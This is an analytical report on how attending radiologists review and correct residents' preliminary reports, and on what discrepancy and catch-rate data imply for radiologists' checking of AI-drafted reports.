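# Attending review of trainee radiology reports as a precedent for oversight of AI drafts

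## How trainee drafts are reviewed, and why they are compared with AI drafts

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and write reports for the doctors treating the patient. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor still training in radiology, called a registrar in the UK) usually looks at the images and writes a preliminary report. An attending (a fully trained radiologist, called a consultant in the UK) then looks at the images too, corrects the draft where needed and signs the final report. The attending is responsible for everything in the final report.

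In some hospitals, a model now drafts the report from the images, and a radiologist edits and signs it. This practice is new, so there is little direct evidence on how well radiologists spot a model's mistakes. There is much more evidence on residents, because researchers have compared their preliminary reports with attendings' final ones since at least 2000. Resident review is therefore the obvious place to look for a prediction about AI drafts. The prediction's accuracy depends on what attendings do with a resident's draft, and on how much of that they still do when there is no resident.

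### From scan to signature

A technologist takes the images and sends them to the hospital's picture archive (usually called PACS), where radiologists view them. The resident opens the examination and dictates a report into separate reporting software. The attending then checks both the images and the report, and can sign the report as it stands or edit it first. If an error is found after signing, the radiologist writes an addendum, a supplementary report attached to the earlier one. In the UK, consultants often review a trainee's provisional report by writing an addendum too, which leaves the trainee's wording in place.

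Hospitals differ in when the attending joins the review. During the day, the resident and the attending go through cases together in a session called a readout. Under University of Toledo (2023) policy, residents review films with an attending during normal working hours and dictate their interpretation. Under the University of Illinois Chicago's *Radiology Resident Supervision* (2023), a first-year resident works directly under an attending, or under a more senior resident with an attending overseeing both, and gets feedback at the readout. The attending can ask why the resident called a shadow pneumonia, and the resident can point to the spot. Some corrections are therefore made aloud, before there is a written draft in which to count them.

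Residents have traditionally worked alone at night. The resident issues a preliminary report, emergency doctors act on it, and an attending reviews the images the next morning. By then the patient may have gone home or had an operation, so a correction may come too late to change treatment. Much of the published data on discrepancies comes from this arrangement, because it leaves two separate reports to compare.

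Some departments have responded by keeping an attending on duty around the clock. The University of Maryland Medical Center's residency, according to its *Curriculum* page, has an attending in the hospital 24 hours a day. The argument for this is that an attending on site can correct a draft before anyone discharges the patient based on it. The argument against is that residents need to make some decisions by themselves before they finish training. *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting*, a study from one academic hospital, presents both sides and calls the safety argument reasonable but easy to overstate as long as nobody has measured the harm. Trainees still draft reports overnight, and Walter, in *Study finds low overall discrepancy rate between residents, attending radiologists*, quotes Vincent Mellnick and colleagues at Washington University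 in St. Louis, who expected trainees to keep issuing preliminary reports in many departments "for the foreseeable future".

### Grading a disagreement

A discrepancy is a difference between two readings of the same examination. It is major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. This classification depends a good deal on the judgment of the attending, who usually makes it while reviewing the case, without knowing the patient's outcome.

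*The Clinical Impact* study offers a partial check on those judgments. At that hospital, the attending classified each discrepancy by where the patient was (discharged, admitted or still in the emergency department) and by urgency (critical, time-dependent or not time-dependent). The researchers then reviewed the records of 1,482 discrepancies to see what the treating doctors did next. They counted a new treatment, a change of medication or a diagnostic procedure as a severe change of management, follow-up imaging as a moderate one, and a phone call or a laboratory test as a mild one. The attending's category correlated with the severity of the change, although more than half of the discrepancies did not change the patient's care. The correlation may be partly self-fulfilling, because a treating doctor who hears that a discrepancy is critical is more likely to act on it.

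Many US radiologists also use a second scale, which comes from peer review between fully qualified colleagues. RADPEER is a program of the American College of Radiology in which radiologists score each other's finished reports. Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues, in *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*, call it the leading method of peer review in the United States and put participation at more than 18,000 radiologists. The American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* gives five scores:

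| Score | Reviewer's judgment of the original reading | Likely to matter clinically? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer concurs | – |
| 2a | Understandable miss | No |
| 2b | Understandable miss | Yes |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time | No |
| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time | Yes |

The number shows how excusable the miss was, and the letter shows how much it matters. "Major" in the sense above is closest to the letter b. The two grades are easy to confuse. A 3a is an embarrassing miss with no consequences, while a 2b is a subtle miss that could hurt somebody. A study that counted every 3 as major would get a different rate of major misses from one that counted every b, even with identical readings.

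Researchers have also applied the RADPEER wording to residents; *The Clinical Impact* study cites a 2012 paper by Maloney, Lomasney and Schomer that did so. A score of 1 means only that the second reader agreed with the first, so a case gets a 1 even if both radiologists overlooked the same fracture. Any count of discrepancies between a resident and an attending likewise misses the errors they share.

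### What US rules demand of the reviewer

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, sets conditions for paying the attending's fee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology* (42 CFR 415.180), it pays for an interpretation if a physician other than a resident performed or reviewed it. This general rule does not mention looking at the images. An earlier version had a second paragraph that required documentation showing that the physician had personally interpreted the study or had reviewed the resident's interpretation with the resident. In the current text, that paragraph contains only the word "reserved".

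The claims manual of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has stricter language. When a resident prepares and signs an interpretation, CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011) requires the attending to indicate that they personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and to either agree with the interpretation or edit it. Medicare does not pay if the attending "only countersigns". If the attending's signature is the only one on the report, Medicare assumes the attending did the whole interpretation.

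The manual distinguishes a review from a countersignature by whether the attending looked at the images. The attending documents this by stating in the record that they looked. This statement has some value as evidence because a false one exposes the attending to penalties, but it doesn't show how long the attending spent on the images.

The other set of rules comes from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residency programs. Under its requirements for diagnostic radiology, faculty must review every study a resident interprets and should sign the report within 24 hours (ACGME, 2026). The 24-hour deadline is less binding, and a program in good standing may depart from it if it has another way of meeting the aim. Neither the accreditation rule on review nor the Medicare passage sets a minimum time for the review or specifies whether the attending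 should look at the images before or after reading the draft.

ACGME is more specific about when residents may work without someone next to them. It distinguishes these levels of supervision:

- Direct supervision, where the supervisor is physically present or is following the work live over a video or similar link.
- Indirect supervision, where the supervisor is elsewhere but immediately available for guidance.
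- Oversight, where the supervisor reviews the work and gives feedback after the patient has received care.

Residents must complete at least 12 months of radiology rotations before they may interpret examinations without direct supervision. After that, a senior resident or a fellow (a doctor in further specialist training) may supervise the night shift if a faculty radiologist is available. The attending's supervision of overnight preliminary reports is therefore mostly oversight, carried out by reading them in the morning, with indirect supervision available by phone.

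The threshold for independent work used to be six months. Diagnostic Imaging's *Residency programs face sweeping changes* covered the proposal to raise it to 12, whose supporters argued that six months is too short to learn to work safely alone. Programs must also assess each resident's competence before independent work begins, and some require much more than a completed form. Cottage Health's *Radiology Resident Physician Supervision Policy* requires residents to pass 12 months of faculty evaluation and then an eight-hour simulated night on call before they take real calls. The department has therefore already tested residents by the time an attending reviews their overnight drafts.

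### Review in name only

Review can break down completely. Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist in Atlanta, ran a company that read X-rays and other images remotely for hospitals in the Southeast that lacked full-time radiologists. According to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), technicians without medical degrees looked at the images and wrote the reports, which went out under Reddy's signature. Over eight months he signed more than 70,000 reports, or roughly 290 a day, but computer records showed he viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Employees signed dozens of reports with his password while he was on flights without internet access. When the government subpoenaed the viewing records, he had staff destroy them and fabricate new ones. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for fraud.

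Reddy's drafters were not residents and his company was not a teaching hospital, so the case is not evidence of how attendings normally behave. It does show that a viewing log can expose an empty review, as it did here. Each report looked like a radiologist's, and the hospitals that received them could not tell otherwise from the text.

A log is less help when the radiologist opens the images only briefly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported on a settlement between the Department of Justice and another company, The Radiology Group, which used unlicensed workers in India to prepare reports. The department said that one of the company's radiologists, who issued more than 100,000 reports, frequently approved CT reports in under 30 seconds. That is plainly too short for a CT scan, which can contain more than 1,000 images. But there is no agreed minimum, and a conscientious attending may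 legitimately be quick when reviewing a good senior resident's report on a simple X-ray.

### The comparison with AI

Researchers at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in Illinois, built an AI model from the network's past data and connected it to the picture archive. According to *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025), the model receives an X-ray and puts a full draft into the reporting software within seconds. The radiologist checks the draft against the images, edits it and issues the final report.

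The terms used for residents' drafts have carried over easily to AI drafts. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (*AI and Chest X-Rays*), Dr. Hong, a radiologist who studies AI in chest X-ray reading, said that generative models produce "preliminary reports for us to review before signing them," words an attending could also use about a resident's drafts.

*Treat AI like a resident*, by the equipment manufacturer GE HealthCare, argues that trust in a resident "often begins with work that can be reviewed quickly and corrected easily", and that radiologists are likely to adopt AI on similar terms. It presents report drafting as a good early use because radiologists can judge the quality of a draft in the ordinary flow of work. Residents then earn more trust by being reliable over many cases, and AI systems are likely to face a similar test. GE HealthCare has a commercial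 interest here, but the argument is sensible. Its weakness is that it assumes radiologists notice bad drafts in the ordinary flow of work. A draft may be quick to review because its errors are easy to see, or only because it is easy to approve without careful checking.

A little arithmetic shows what the comparison needs. Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer puts right), and *i* the share of correct drafts into which the reviewer introduces a new error. The share of final reports that are wrong is then

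$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,i$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 resident drafts are wrong and attendings fix 40 of them, a catch rate of 80%. Ten errors reach the final report. A department that counts only corrections would record 40. It would also record 40 if 200 drafts were wrong and attendings caught 20% of them, but then 160 errors would reach the final report. The correction rate is the same in both cases, so comparing AI drafts with resident drafts requires knowing the drafts' error rate and, separately, the reviewers' catch rate.

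Anyone relying on the resident analogy also needs a reason to expect the catch rate to stay the same when a model writes the drafts. Suppose a model makes 25 errors per 1,000, half as many as the residents did. If radiologists still catch 80%, five errors get through, compared with 10 for the residents. If they catch only 40%, 15 get through, which is worse than with the residents even though the drafts are better. The break-even point is 60%. Better drafts don't guarantee a catch rate above that, because the rate depends on the kind of errors in the draft, the reviewer's skill and how hard the reviewer looks. An attending who knows that a second-year resident wrote the report at 4 a.m. has some idea of where to look. The resident analogy can't establish whether radiologists have anything comparable to guide them when they review a model's draft, so that question requires separate evidence.

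## How often the final report differs from the trainee's draft

Many hospitals log how often the attending disagrees with a resident's draft, but they seldom know how many drafts are wrong. In several large US series, attendings recorded a major discrepancy in about 1% to 3% of preliminary reports. In some smaller studies, the total discrepancy rate was around 14%. Most of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which scans they included.

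### The large series

In *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment*, Weinberg, Richter and colleagues (2015) followed 93 residents who issued preliminary reports on 416,413 examinations while on call between October 2009 and December 2013. Faculty scored the residents' work on a modified RADPEER scale, and the major discrepancy rate was 1.7%. They gave only 135,902 scores, however, so the rate appears to describe about a third of the reports. The rate for all the reports would be lower if attendings were more likely to score a report when they disagreed with it, and higher if they skipped the scoring on the busiest mornings, when there may have been more to correct.

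Cooper, Goodhartz and colleagues (2008), in *Radiology Resident Interpretations of On-call Imaging Studies*, used a quality-assurance database with 141,381 examinations from January 2000 to March 2007. An attending had graded each one from 0 (no discrepancy) to 3 (major discrepancy). Attendings agreed with the resident in 95.7% of cases and gave a grade of 1 in 3.3%, 2 in 0.9% and 3 in 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues report a major discrepancy rate of 1.0%, which combines grades 2 and 3. Counting only grade 3 would make the rate about eight times lower.

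*Overnight radiology resident discrepancies at a large pediatric hospital* (Dinh, Yazdani and colleagues, 2022) examined 21,560 preliminary reports that 39 residents issued over one year. Faculty found major discrepancies in 1.01% of the reports and minor ones in 4.47%. The residents came from three programs of very different sizes, but discrepancy rates did not differ significantly between programs.

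The table gives the major discrepancy rates in these series. The years are years of radiology training. (Many US papers count from the end of medical school instead, so their "PGY-3" is a second-year radiology resident.)

| | Weinberg and colleagues | Cooper and colleagues | Dinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| X-ray | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Ultrasound | 0.6% | – | 0.6% |
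| CT | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| MR | 3.7% | – | 11.2% |
| First-year residents | – | 1.0% | – |
| Second-year residents | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Third-year residents | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Fourth-year residents | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

CT has a higher rate than X-ray in every column, which isn't surprising because a CT scan contains many more images. The 11.2% for MR in children is less alarming than it looks because it must rest on few scans. Given the other rates, MR can't have made up more than about 4% of the examinations, or the overall rate would have been above 1.0%. A child who gets an MR scan in the middle of the night is also likely to be a difficult case.

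*On-Call Radiology Resident Discrepancies* (Mellnick, Raptis and colleagues, 2016) covers 153,420 after-hours examinations from 2013 and 2014. It reports 2,169 discrepancies of every kind (1.4%), classified by urgency and patient location. Only 10 were critical. The overall rate is well below the combined rates of major and minor discrepancies in the other series (4.3% for Cooper and colleagues and 5.5% for Dinh and colleagues). The residents may have been better, but it seems more likely that their attendings didn't log small differences.

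### Studies that find far more

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 993 CT and MR examinations that 11 registrars reported over 21 nights in 2022 in Nottingham, UK. Consultants who reviewed the scans the next morning disagreed with the registrar in 144 cases (14.5%). The UK has no agreed benchmark for this rate, although *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients* (Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2016) reports a national audit of one type of scan. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same overall rate at a hospital in Pondicherry, India, with discrepancies in 175 of 1,250 on-call CT scans (14%).

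These totals are eight times the 1.7% reported by Weinberg and colleagues, but they include minor discrepancies. Of the 144 discrepancies in Nottingham, 88 would not have altered the patient's immediate treatment. Another 38, which Dean and colleagues call "significant", could have altered it but were unlikely to cause lasting harm. They call only the remaining 18, which were missed critical findings, "major". In most US series, the 38 would probably count as major too, since they could have changed treatment. Counting both groups gives Nottingham a rate of 5.6%, close to the 6% of scans with a major discrepancy in Pondicherry.

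The comparison should also account for the type of scan. Neither hospital's sample included X-rays, which lower the average in the large US series, so it is fairer to compare 5.6% with the 2.4% for CT and 3.7% for MR that Weinberg and colleagues report. After this adjustment, the gap is roughly twofold, down from the original eightfold.

The rate can vary this much within a single study, depending on what counts as a discrepancy. *Preliminary Radiology Resident Interpretations Versus Final Attending Radiologist Interpretations* (Ruchman, Jaeger and colleagues, 2007) reported a major discrepancy rate of 2.6% across 11,908 examinations that residents at a community hospital had read after hours. According to Yee's *Residents' reads reliable, study says*, there were 312 major discrepancies, such as appendicitis, and 2,545 minor ones, such as renal cysts, for a combined rate of 24%. The rate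 also depends on how uncertain answers are counted. In *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations*, residents and staff radiologists disagreed on 8.6% of 694 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. In many of these cases, one of the two had called the scan indeterminate. Among scans that both had called either positive or negative, they disagreed on 3.5%.

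Case mix is harder to adjust for. When a resident correctly reads a scan as normal, it counts as an agreement, so a department that scans many healthy people will have a low discrepancy rate even if its residents are mediocre. Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, studied a much sicker group. The doctors of all 1,132 patients had phoned the on-call resident with a question about abdominal imaging, and 359 of the patients had a potentially life-threatening finding such as active bleeding or a blocked bowel. An important discrepancy occurred in 30 patients, which is 2.6% of everyone in the study but 8.4% of those with a potentially life-threatening finding.

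Who does the comparing also affects the rate:

- Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, asked emergency physicians in Toronto to log the misreadings they considered clinically significant. The physicians logged 28 out of 18,185 examinations, or 0.15%. The count depended on busy doctors remembering to write in a study binder, so it is probably too low.
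- Son, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, counted only discrepancies on CT and MR for which an emergency department in Korea recalled a patient it had already discharged. They found 759 among 171,419, or 0.4%.
- In Pondicherry, senior consultants who had not worked on the case compared the two written reports. Someone whose only task is to look for differences will find more of them than an attending who logs them between cases.

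Attendings also differ in how readily they issue a discrepancy. *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates* describes wide variation among them over five years of on-call reports by second-year radiology residents. The study also simulated the discrepancy rates that a perfectly average resident would get. For chest CT, the simulated rates had a mean of 2.96% and a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points, compared with 2.31 points for the real residents. A good part of the difference between residents could therefore be luck, including which attending reviews the scan. *What factors affect the discrepancy rate between preliminary resident interpretations* reports a regression on about 22,000 neuroimaging studies at the University of Florida, in which differences among the nine attendings explained more of the variance than any other factor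 in the model.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 58 studies, covering 388,123 CT examinations of adults, suggests an even larger effect. The pooled rate was 7.7% for all discrepancies and 2.4% for major ones. The major rate was 2.0% in the 43 studies where the second radiologist could see the first report, and 12.1% in the five where the second radiologist could not. The 12.1% figure comes from few studies and has a wide 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 29.4%). The studies also differed in other ways, so blinding may not explain the whole gap. Still, a sixfold difference is a good reason to doubt that the recorded rate measures only trainees' errors.

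Overnight supervision can affect the discrepancy rate. Diagnostic Imaging covered a study of 17 residents who read 29,636 examinations with an attending in the hospital around the clock. Their discrepancy rates were 0.8% for X-rays, 0.5% for CT, 0.1% for ultrasound and 1.1% for MR, all lower than the corresponding rates Weinberg and colleagues found. Attendings probably corrected some errors in conversation, as at a daytime readout, before the residents put them in a report.

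### Junior and senior residents

In the large series, the discrepancy rate falls only slightly as residents gain experience. Weinberg and colleagues found a drop from 1.8% to 1.5% over three years of training. Cooper and colleagues found that overall agreement rose from 95.4% for first-year residents to 96.1% for fourth-year residents. That difference is statistically significant because the sample is enormous, but it amounts to only seven reports per thousand.

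Mellnick and colleagues even found that the discrepancy rate rose with training, from 1.31% in the second year of radiology training to 1.65% in the third and 1.88% in the fourth. Walter quotes their explanation that senior residents read most of the inpatient scans, which had a higher discrepancy rate (1.8%) than the emergency scans. This is plausible but can't fully explain the increase, because a fourth-year resident who read only inpatient scans would have an expected rate of 1.8%, slightly below the actual 1.88%. The senior residents may have had the harder inpatient cases, or the remaining difference may be chance.

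The smaller studies don't settle whether discrepancies fall with seniority. Dean and colleagues found no significant link between the two, but only 11 registrars took part. Vijayakumar and colleagues report that the discrepancy rate fell from 18% among first-year residents to 7% among third-year residents, but their counts by year add up to 152 discrepancies, not the 175 they report overall. Even if all 23 missing discrepancies belonged to third-year residents, that group's rate would be about 13%, which is still below the first-year rate, but by much less.

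Residents improve more over three years than the flat trend in the US data shows, because departments give them harder work as they get better. The residents in these series had also qualified for call, so the weakest beginners were not issuing reports on their own. Fatigue may matter too. *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents* (Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues, 2013) found more major discrepancies in the last two hours of consecutive 12-hour shifts, whereas Dean and colleagues saw no clear pattern by hour.

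### Residents compared with qualified radiologists

Radiologists disagree with each other as well as with residents. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, estimates that errors and discrepancies occur in 3% to 5% of reports in everyday practice. The 4.3% total in Cooper and colleagues' database is near the middle of that range.

The 2014 meta-analysis found a pooled major discrepancy rate on CT of 2.2% when a resident had read the scan first and 2.9% when a staff radiologist had, but the difference was not significant. The staff estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 6.7%), so the data are compatible with a staff rate anywhere from about half the residents' rate to three times it.

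Cooper and colleagues similarly compared residents' discrepancy rates with those from an earlier study of 20,286 readings by attendings, scored under RADPEER. The significant discrepancy rate on X-rays was 0.65% for both groups. On CT it was 1.79% for residents and 1.7% for attendings. Although the rates for each type of scan were almost equal, the residents' overall rate was about 30% higher (1.04% versus 0.8%), probably because CT made up a larger share of their work.

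*Preliminary Reports in the Emergency Department* (Branstetter, Morgan and colleagues, 2007) provides the best direct comparison of residents with attendings who are reading outside their own specialty. Attendings at academic hospitals usually specialize in one area, such as the brain or the chest, but an attending covering the emergency department has to read whatever comes in. At one large academic center, residents, attendings and emergency clinicians entered preliminary readings into the same system, and a final radiologist later reviewed them. The analysis covered 65,780 reports and counted only differences that might immediately affect the patient's care.

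| Who wrote the preliminary report | All examinations | X-ray | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Junior attendings | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Senior attendings | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Emergency clinicians | 2.5% | 2.4% | 4.1% |

The differences among the radiologists were not significant. For CT, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between senior attendings and residents ran from 0.1 percentage points in the attendings' favor to 1.0 in the residents' favor, so the senior attendings are unlikely to have had a large advantage. The clinicians did clearly worse, but their overall rate of 2.5% doesn't show this because 98% of their readings were of X-rays, where the radiologists had far fewer discrepancies.

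A matching specialty may not have helped the attendings much. Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* describes data from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. When a scan matched the radiologist's specialist training, the discrepancy rate was no lower for common examinations. It was higher for advanced examinations (1.45 times as high for major discrepancies), perhaps because specialists received the harder scans.

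All these comparisons use a second radiologist's opinion as the standard, so they don't prove that residents and attendings are equally accurate. They do suggest that some of attendings' changes to residents' drafts reflect ordinary disagreement rather than the trainee's inexperience, and that attendings would make similar changes to another attending's draft.

### What happened to the patients

The fullest account of the consequences comes from the 1,482 discrepancies in *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting*. The treating doctors changed the patient's management in 661 cases, which is 44.6% of the discrepancies and 0.62% of all examinations. The second percentage implies a total of about 107,000 examinations. The most common changes were:

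- Follow-up imaging: 282 cases
- A change of medication: 102 cases
- A phone call to the patient or a doctor: 87 cases
- A therapeutic intervention: 81 cases

Fifty patients (3.3% of the discrepancies) had a procedure, including surgery, or about one for every 2,100 examinations. Fractures and pneumonia were the most common disputed diagnoses. Discrepancies on X-rays changed management about as often as those on CT (46% and 44%), but the changes after CT were more likely to be severe. The researchers estimated the recall rate for discharged patients at 2.6%.

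A change of management shows that the correction mattered, but not that the delay hurt anybody, since a patient who starts an antibiotic in the morning may do just as well as one who started it at midnight. Ruchman and colleagues tried to measure harm by reviewing the charts of patients with major discrepancies. They judged that the discrepancy had no significant effect on management in 92.8% of cases, some negative effect in 6.9% and a significant negative effect in 0.3%, or one of the 312 cases. These judgments are uncertain. When the group presented nearly the same data at a conference, in *Comparison of Preliminary Radiology Resident Interpretations versus Final Attending Interpretations* (Ruchman, Jaeger and colleagues, 2005), the figures were 8.8% for some negative effect and 0.5% for a significant one.

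Outcomes are worse in studies that start with sicker patients or more serious errors. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 33 of the 64 patients with a discrepancy had delayed surgery or a delayed interventional procedure. Son and colleagues followed 686 of the patients their hospital had recalled. The hospital admitted 147 of them (21.4%), and 41 of the 686 (6.0%) had an adverse outcome, which in 40 cases was a delayed operation. None died in the hospital within 30 days. Admission was more common when the final report took over nine hours (24.4%) than when it came sooner (17.2%).

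Vijayakumar and colleagues report delayed treatment in 10 of their 75 major discrepancies, without any adverse clinical outcome. Dean and colleagues checked the records of their discrepant cases two years later and found no documented harm. Consultants had corrected all of those reports the next morning, so the result can't show what would have happened without review.

A correction also has to reach the patient. In the series by Mellnick and colleagues, 502 patients had already left the hospital when the attending found the discrepancy. Two of them had critical findings, and Walter quotes the researchers as saying that neither came to harm. About 300 of the others had findings that were not urgent, and the radiologists took responsibility for telling these patients or their doctors. They phoned where they could and sent registered letters to about a quarter, but they lost track of 8% of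 this group, or roughly 24 people.

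## Why the recorded rate understates trainee error

The attending who reviews a draft also produces the data on how good the drafts are. If the attending overlooks an error, or corrects it without logging the change, the department records that the attending agreed with the draft.

A short formula separates these steps. Let *p* be the share of drafts with a major error, *c* the catch rate, *r* the share of corrections that the attending logs, and *f* the share of correct drafts that the attending logs as discrepant. The recorded discrepancy rate is then

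$$D = p\,c\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

The first part counts real errors that the attending caught and logged. The second counts correct drafts that the attending marked as discrepant, by mistake or over a matter of opinion.

Take the 1.7% that Weinberg and colleagues recorded, and suppose for now that *f* is zero. Two very different departments could produce that rate (the other numbers are invented):

| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
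|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a major error (*p*) | 2% | 5% |
| Errors the attending catches (*c*) | 85% | 68% |
| Corrections the attending logs (*r*) | 100% | 50% |
| Recorded rate (*D*) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Final reports still wrong, *p*(1 − *c*) | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The second department has two and a half times as many wrong drafts and leaves more than five times as many errors in its final reports.

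The recorded rate could also be too high. In Department 1, it would exceed the true error rate if attendings wrongly logged just over 0.3% of the correct drafts. *D* understates trainee error only if unlogged errors outnumber false discrepancies, and the available evidence suggests they do, by a wide margin.

### Corrections that nobody logged

The most direct evidence comes from Brown, Dickerson and colleagues (2016), in *"Concordance" Revisited*. They randomly selected 119 urgent CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for which the signing attending had called the resident's preliminary report concordant with the final one. The recorded rate of major discrepancies in this sample was therefore 0%. Nine blinded specialists from emergency medicine, internal medicine and abdominal radiology then read both reports and scored the preliminary one on its urgent findings:

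1. Concordant
2. Minor differences
3. Major differences that would not alter the patient's management
4. Major differences that would alter it

A score counted if a majority of the specialists in a field agreed on it.

| Specialists | Major differences (score 3 or 4) | Differences that would alter management (score 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 37 of 119 (31%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |
| Internal medicine | 17 of 119 (14%) | 6 of 119 (5%) |
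| Abdominal radiology | 22 of 119 (18%) | 16 of 119 (13%) |

The change the specialists predicted most often was a consultation with another specialty (3% to 13% of scans, depending on who was judging), followed by further imaging (1% to 10%). They expected an operation in 1% to 3%.

The specialists compared the text of the draft with the text of the final report, so every difference they found was a change the attending had already made. The study therefore reveals unlogged corrections, which lower the estimate of *r* in the formula. It contains no information about errors that attendings failed to catch, because a finding that both radiologists missed would be absent from both texts and the pair would look concordant.

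Combining these figures with the 2.4% major discrepancy rate for CT in the series by Weinberg and colleagues gives a rough idea of how low *r* might be. Out of 1,000 scans, attendings would log 24 major discrepancies and call the other 976 concordant. If 18% of those 976 had major differences, there would be about 180 unlogged corrections, and attendings would have logged only 12% of the total. With the lowest figure in the table, the 5% from internal medicine, they would have logged about a third. This calculation mixes data from different hospitals, and 119 scans is a small sample, so neither result is a good estimate of *r* at any particular hospital. But *r* would have to be far below 100% to produce results like these.

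The specialists may also have been too strict. Their only task was to look for differences, and they predicted changes in management without checking what happened to the patients. The specialties also disagreed with each other, with the emergency physicians predicting a change in management for three times as many scans as the internists did. Even so, the abdominal radiologists, who belong to the same specialty as the attendings who had called these reports concordant, found major differences in almost one in five.

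Some hospitals use the same form to log a discrepancy and to tell the treating doctors about it, so an unlogged correction can matter to the patient as well as to the statistics. Stanford introduced a triplicate carbon-copy form for both purposes. *Discordance Rates Between Preliminary and Final Radiology Reports on Cross-sectional Imaging Studies* describes 21 weeks of its use, during which the emergency department requested 2,830 scans after hours. The radiology archive had a form for 2,311 of them (82%), and 47 of those forms (2.0%) recorded a discrepancy.

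To check whether the other 519 scans were different, the researchers took a random sample of 104 and found a scanned copy of the form in the electronic record for 71. Three of those forms (4.2%) recorded a discrepancy. The difference from 2.0% was not statistically significant, but 71 forms were too few to detect a difference of that size reliably, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 11.9%. If the rate for all 519 scans was 4.2%, the overall rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.4%. If it was 11.9%, the overall rate would be 3.8%.

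Missing forms were also far from random. The odds of finding a paper form were about seven times higher for body scans than for neuroradiology, and much lower for ultrasound and MRI than for CT. The remaining 33 scans in the sample had no form in either place. The check is reassuring about lost paperwork, but it can't detect the problem Brown and colleagues found, in which the attending completes the review and changes the report but still records an agreement.

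Attendings' corrections can be wrong too, which would raise *f*. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, collected the edits that attendings had made to trainees' reports on 50 abdominal CT scans from an emergency department in Seattle. A radiologist with 10 years' experience after board certification compared each of the 255 edits with the images, and agreed with 220 (86%), partly agreed with 27 and considered 8 (3%) incorrect or unnecessary. These figures probably overstate the attendings' accuracy a little, since agreeing with a proposed edit is easier than arriving at it independently. Still, they give no reason to think that a large share of corrections are false alarms.

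Most of the edits were unimportant, however. The radiologist rated 184 as negligible, 52 as moderate and 19 as critical. Two-thirds were additions, partly because the hospital's residents often check quickly for urgent findings at night and leave the rest for the attending to describe. An attending who adds a paragraph about a harmless cyst has changed the report a good deal without correcting a mistake, and has good reason not to log the change.

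### Attendings who log more than others

Attendings log very different shares of trainee errors, so the recorded rate is inconsistent as well as too low. *Factors Affecting Attending Agreement with Resident Early Readings of Computed Tomography* (Sistrom and Deitte, 2008) lists the results for each of the nine attendings in the neuroimaging study at the University of Florida. One attending recorded a disagreement with significant clinical impact in 5.1% of 1,697 readings, and another in 0.2% of 5,546. The first attending reviewed 8% of the readings but accounted for 47% of the significant disagreements. Without this attending, the department's rate would have been 0.5% instead of 0.9%.

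Suppose the two attendings reviewed drafts of similar quality, so that *p* was the same for both. If all of the first attending's disagreements were real errors, then at least 5.1% of drafts were wrong, and the second attending logged no more than about one error in 22. If the second attending's rate was right, more than 95% of the first attending's significant disagreements were not real errors. The true error rate is probably somewhere in between, but the log is not enough to determine it.

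The two may have reviewed different kinds of scans, which would explain part of the gap. But after Sistrom and Deitte adjusted for scan type and body area, the attending still accounted for 61% of the variation their model explained, compared with 15% for the resident. Both are small shares of the total variation, because the model explained only about a tenth of it. Most of the unexplained variation presumably depends on the individual scans.

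An editorial on the study, *What factors affect the discrepancy rate between preliminary resident interpretations*, argues that the attendings read the images similarly but filled in the forms differently. Radiologists train for years to interpret scans but get no comparable training in grading disagreements with colleagues. Some might log a resident's failure to mention an air-filled nasal turbinate, a harmless variation, while others would not. One attending might grade mild brain shrinkage in a 40-year-old as minimal, and another might grade it as significant because it can be an early sign of HIV infection. Some attendings may also log a disagreement mainly to make sure the resident gets feedback.

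All of this is plausible, but the editorial dismisses the alternative, that some attendings see more on the images, on the grounds that most academic neuroradiologists wouldn't believe it, which isn't evidence. An attending with a high rate may be a better reader (high *c*), a more diligent logger (high *r*) or a fussier one (high *f*). These possibilities have very different consequences for patients, and someone would have to re-read the scans to tell them apart.

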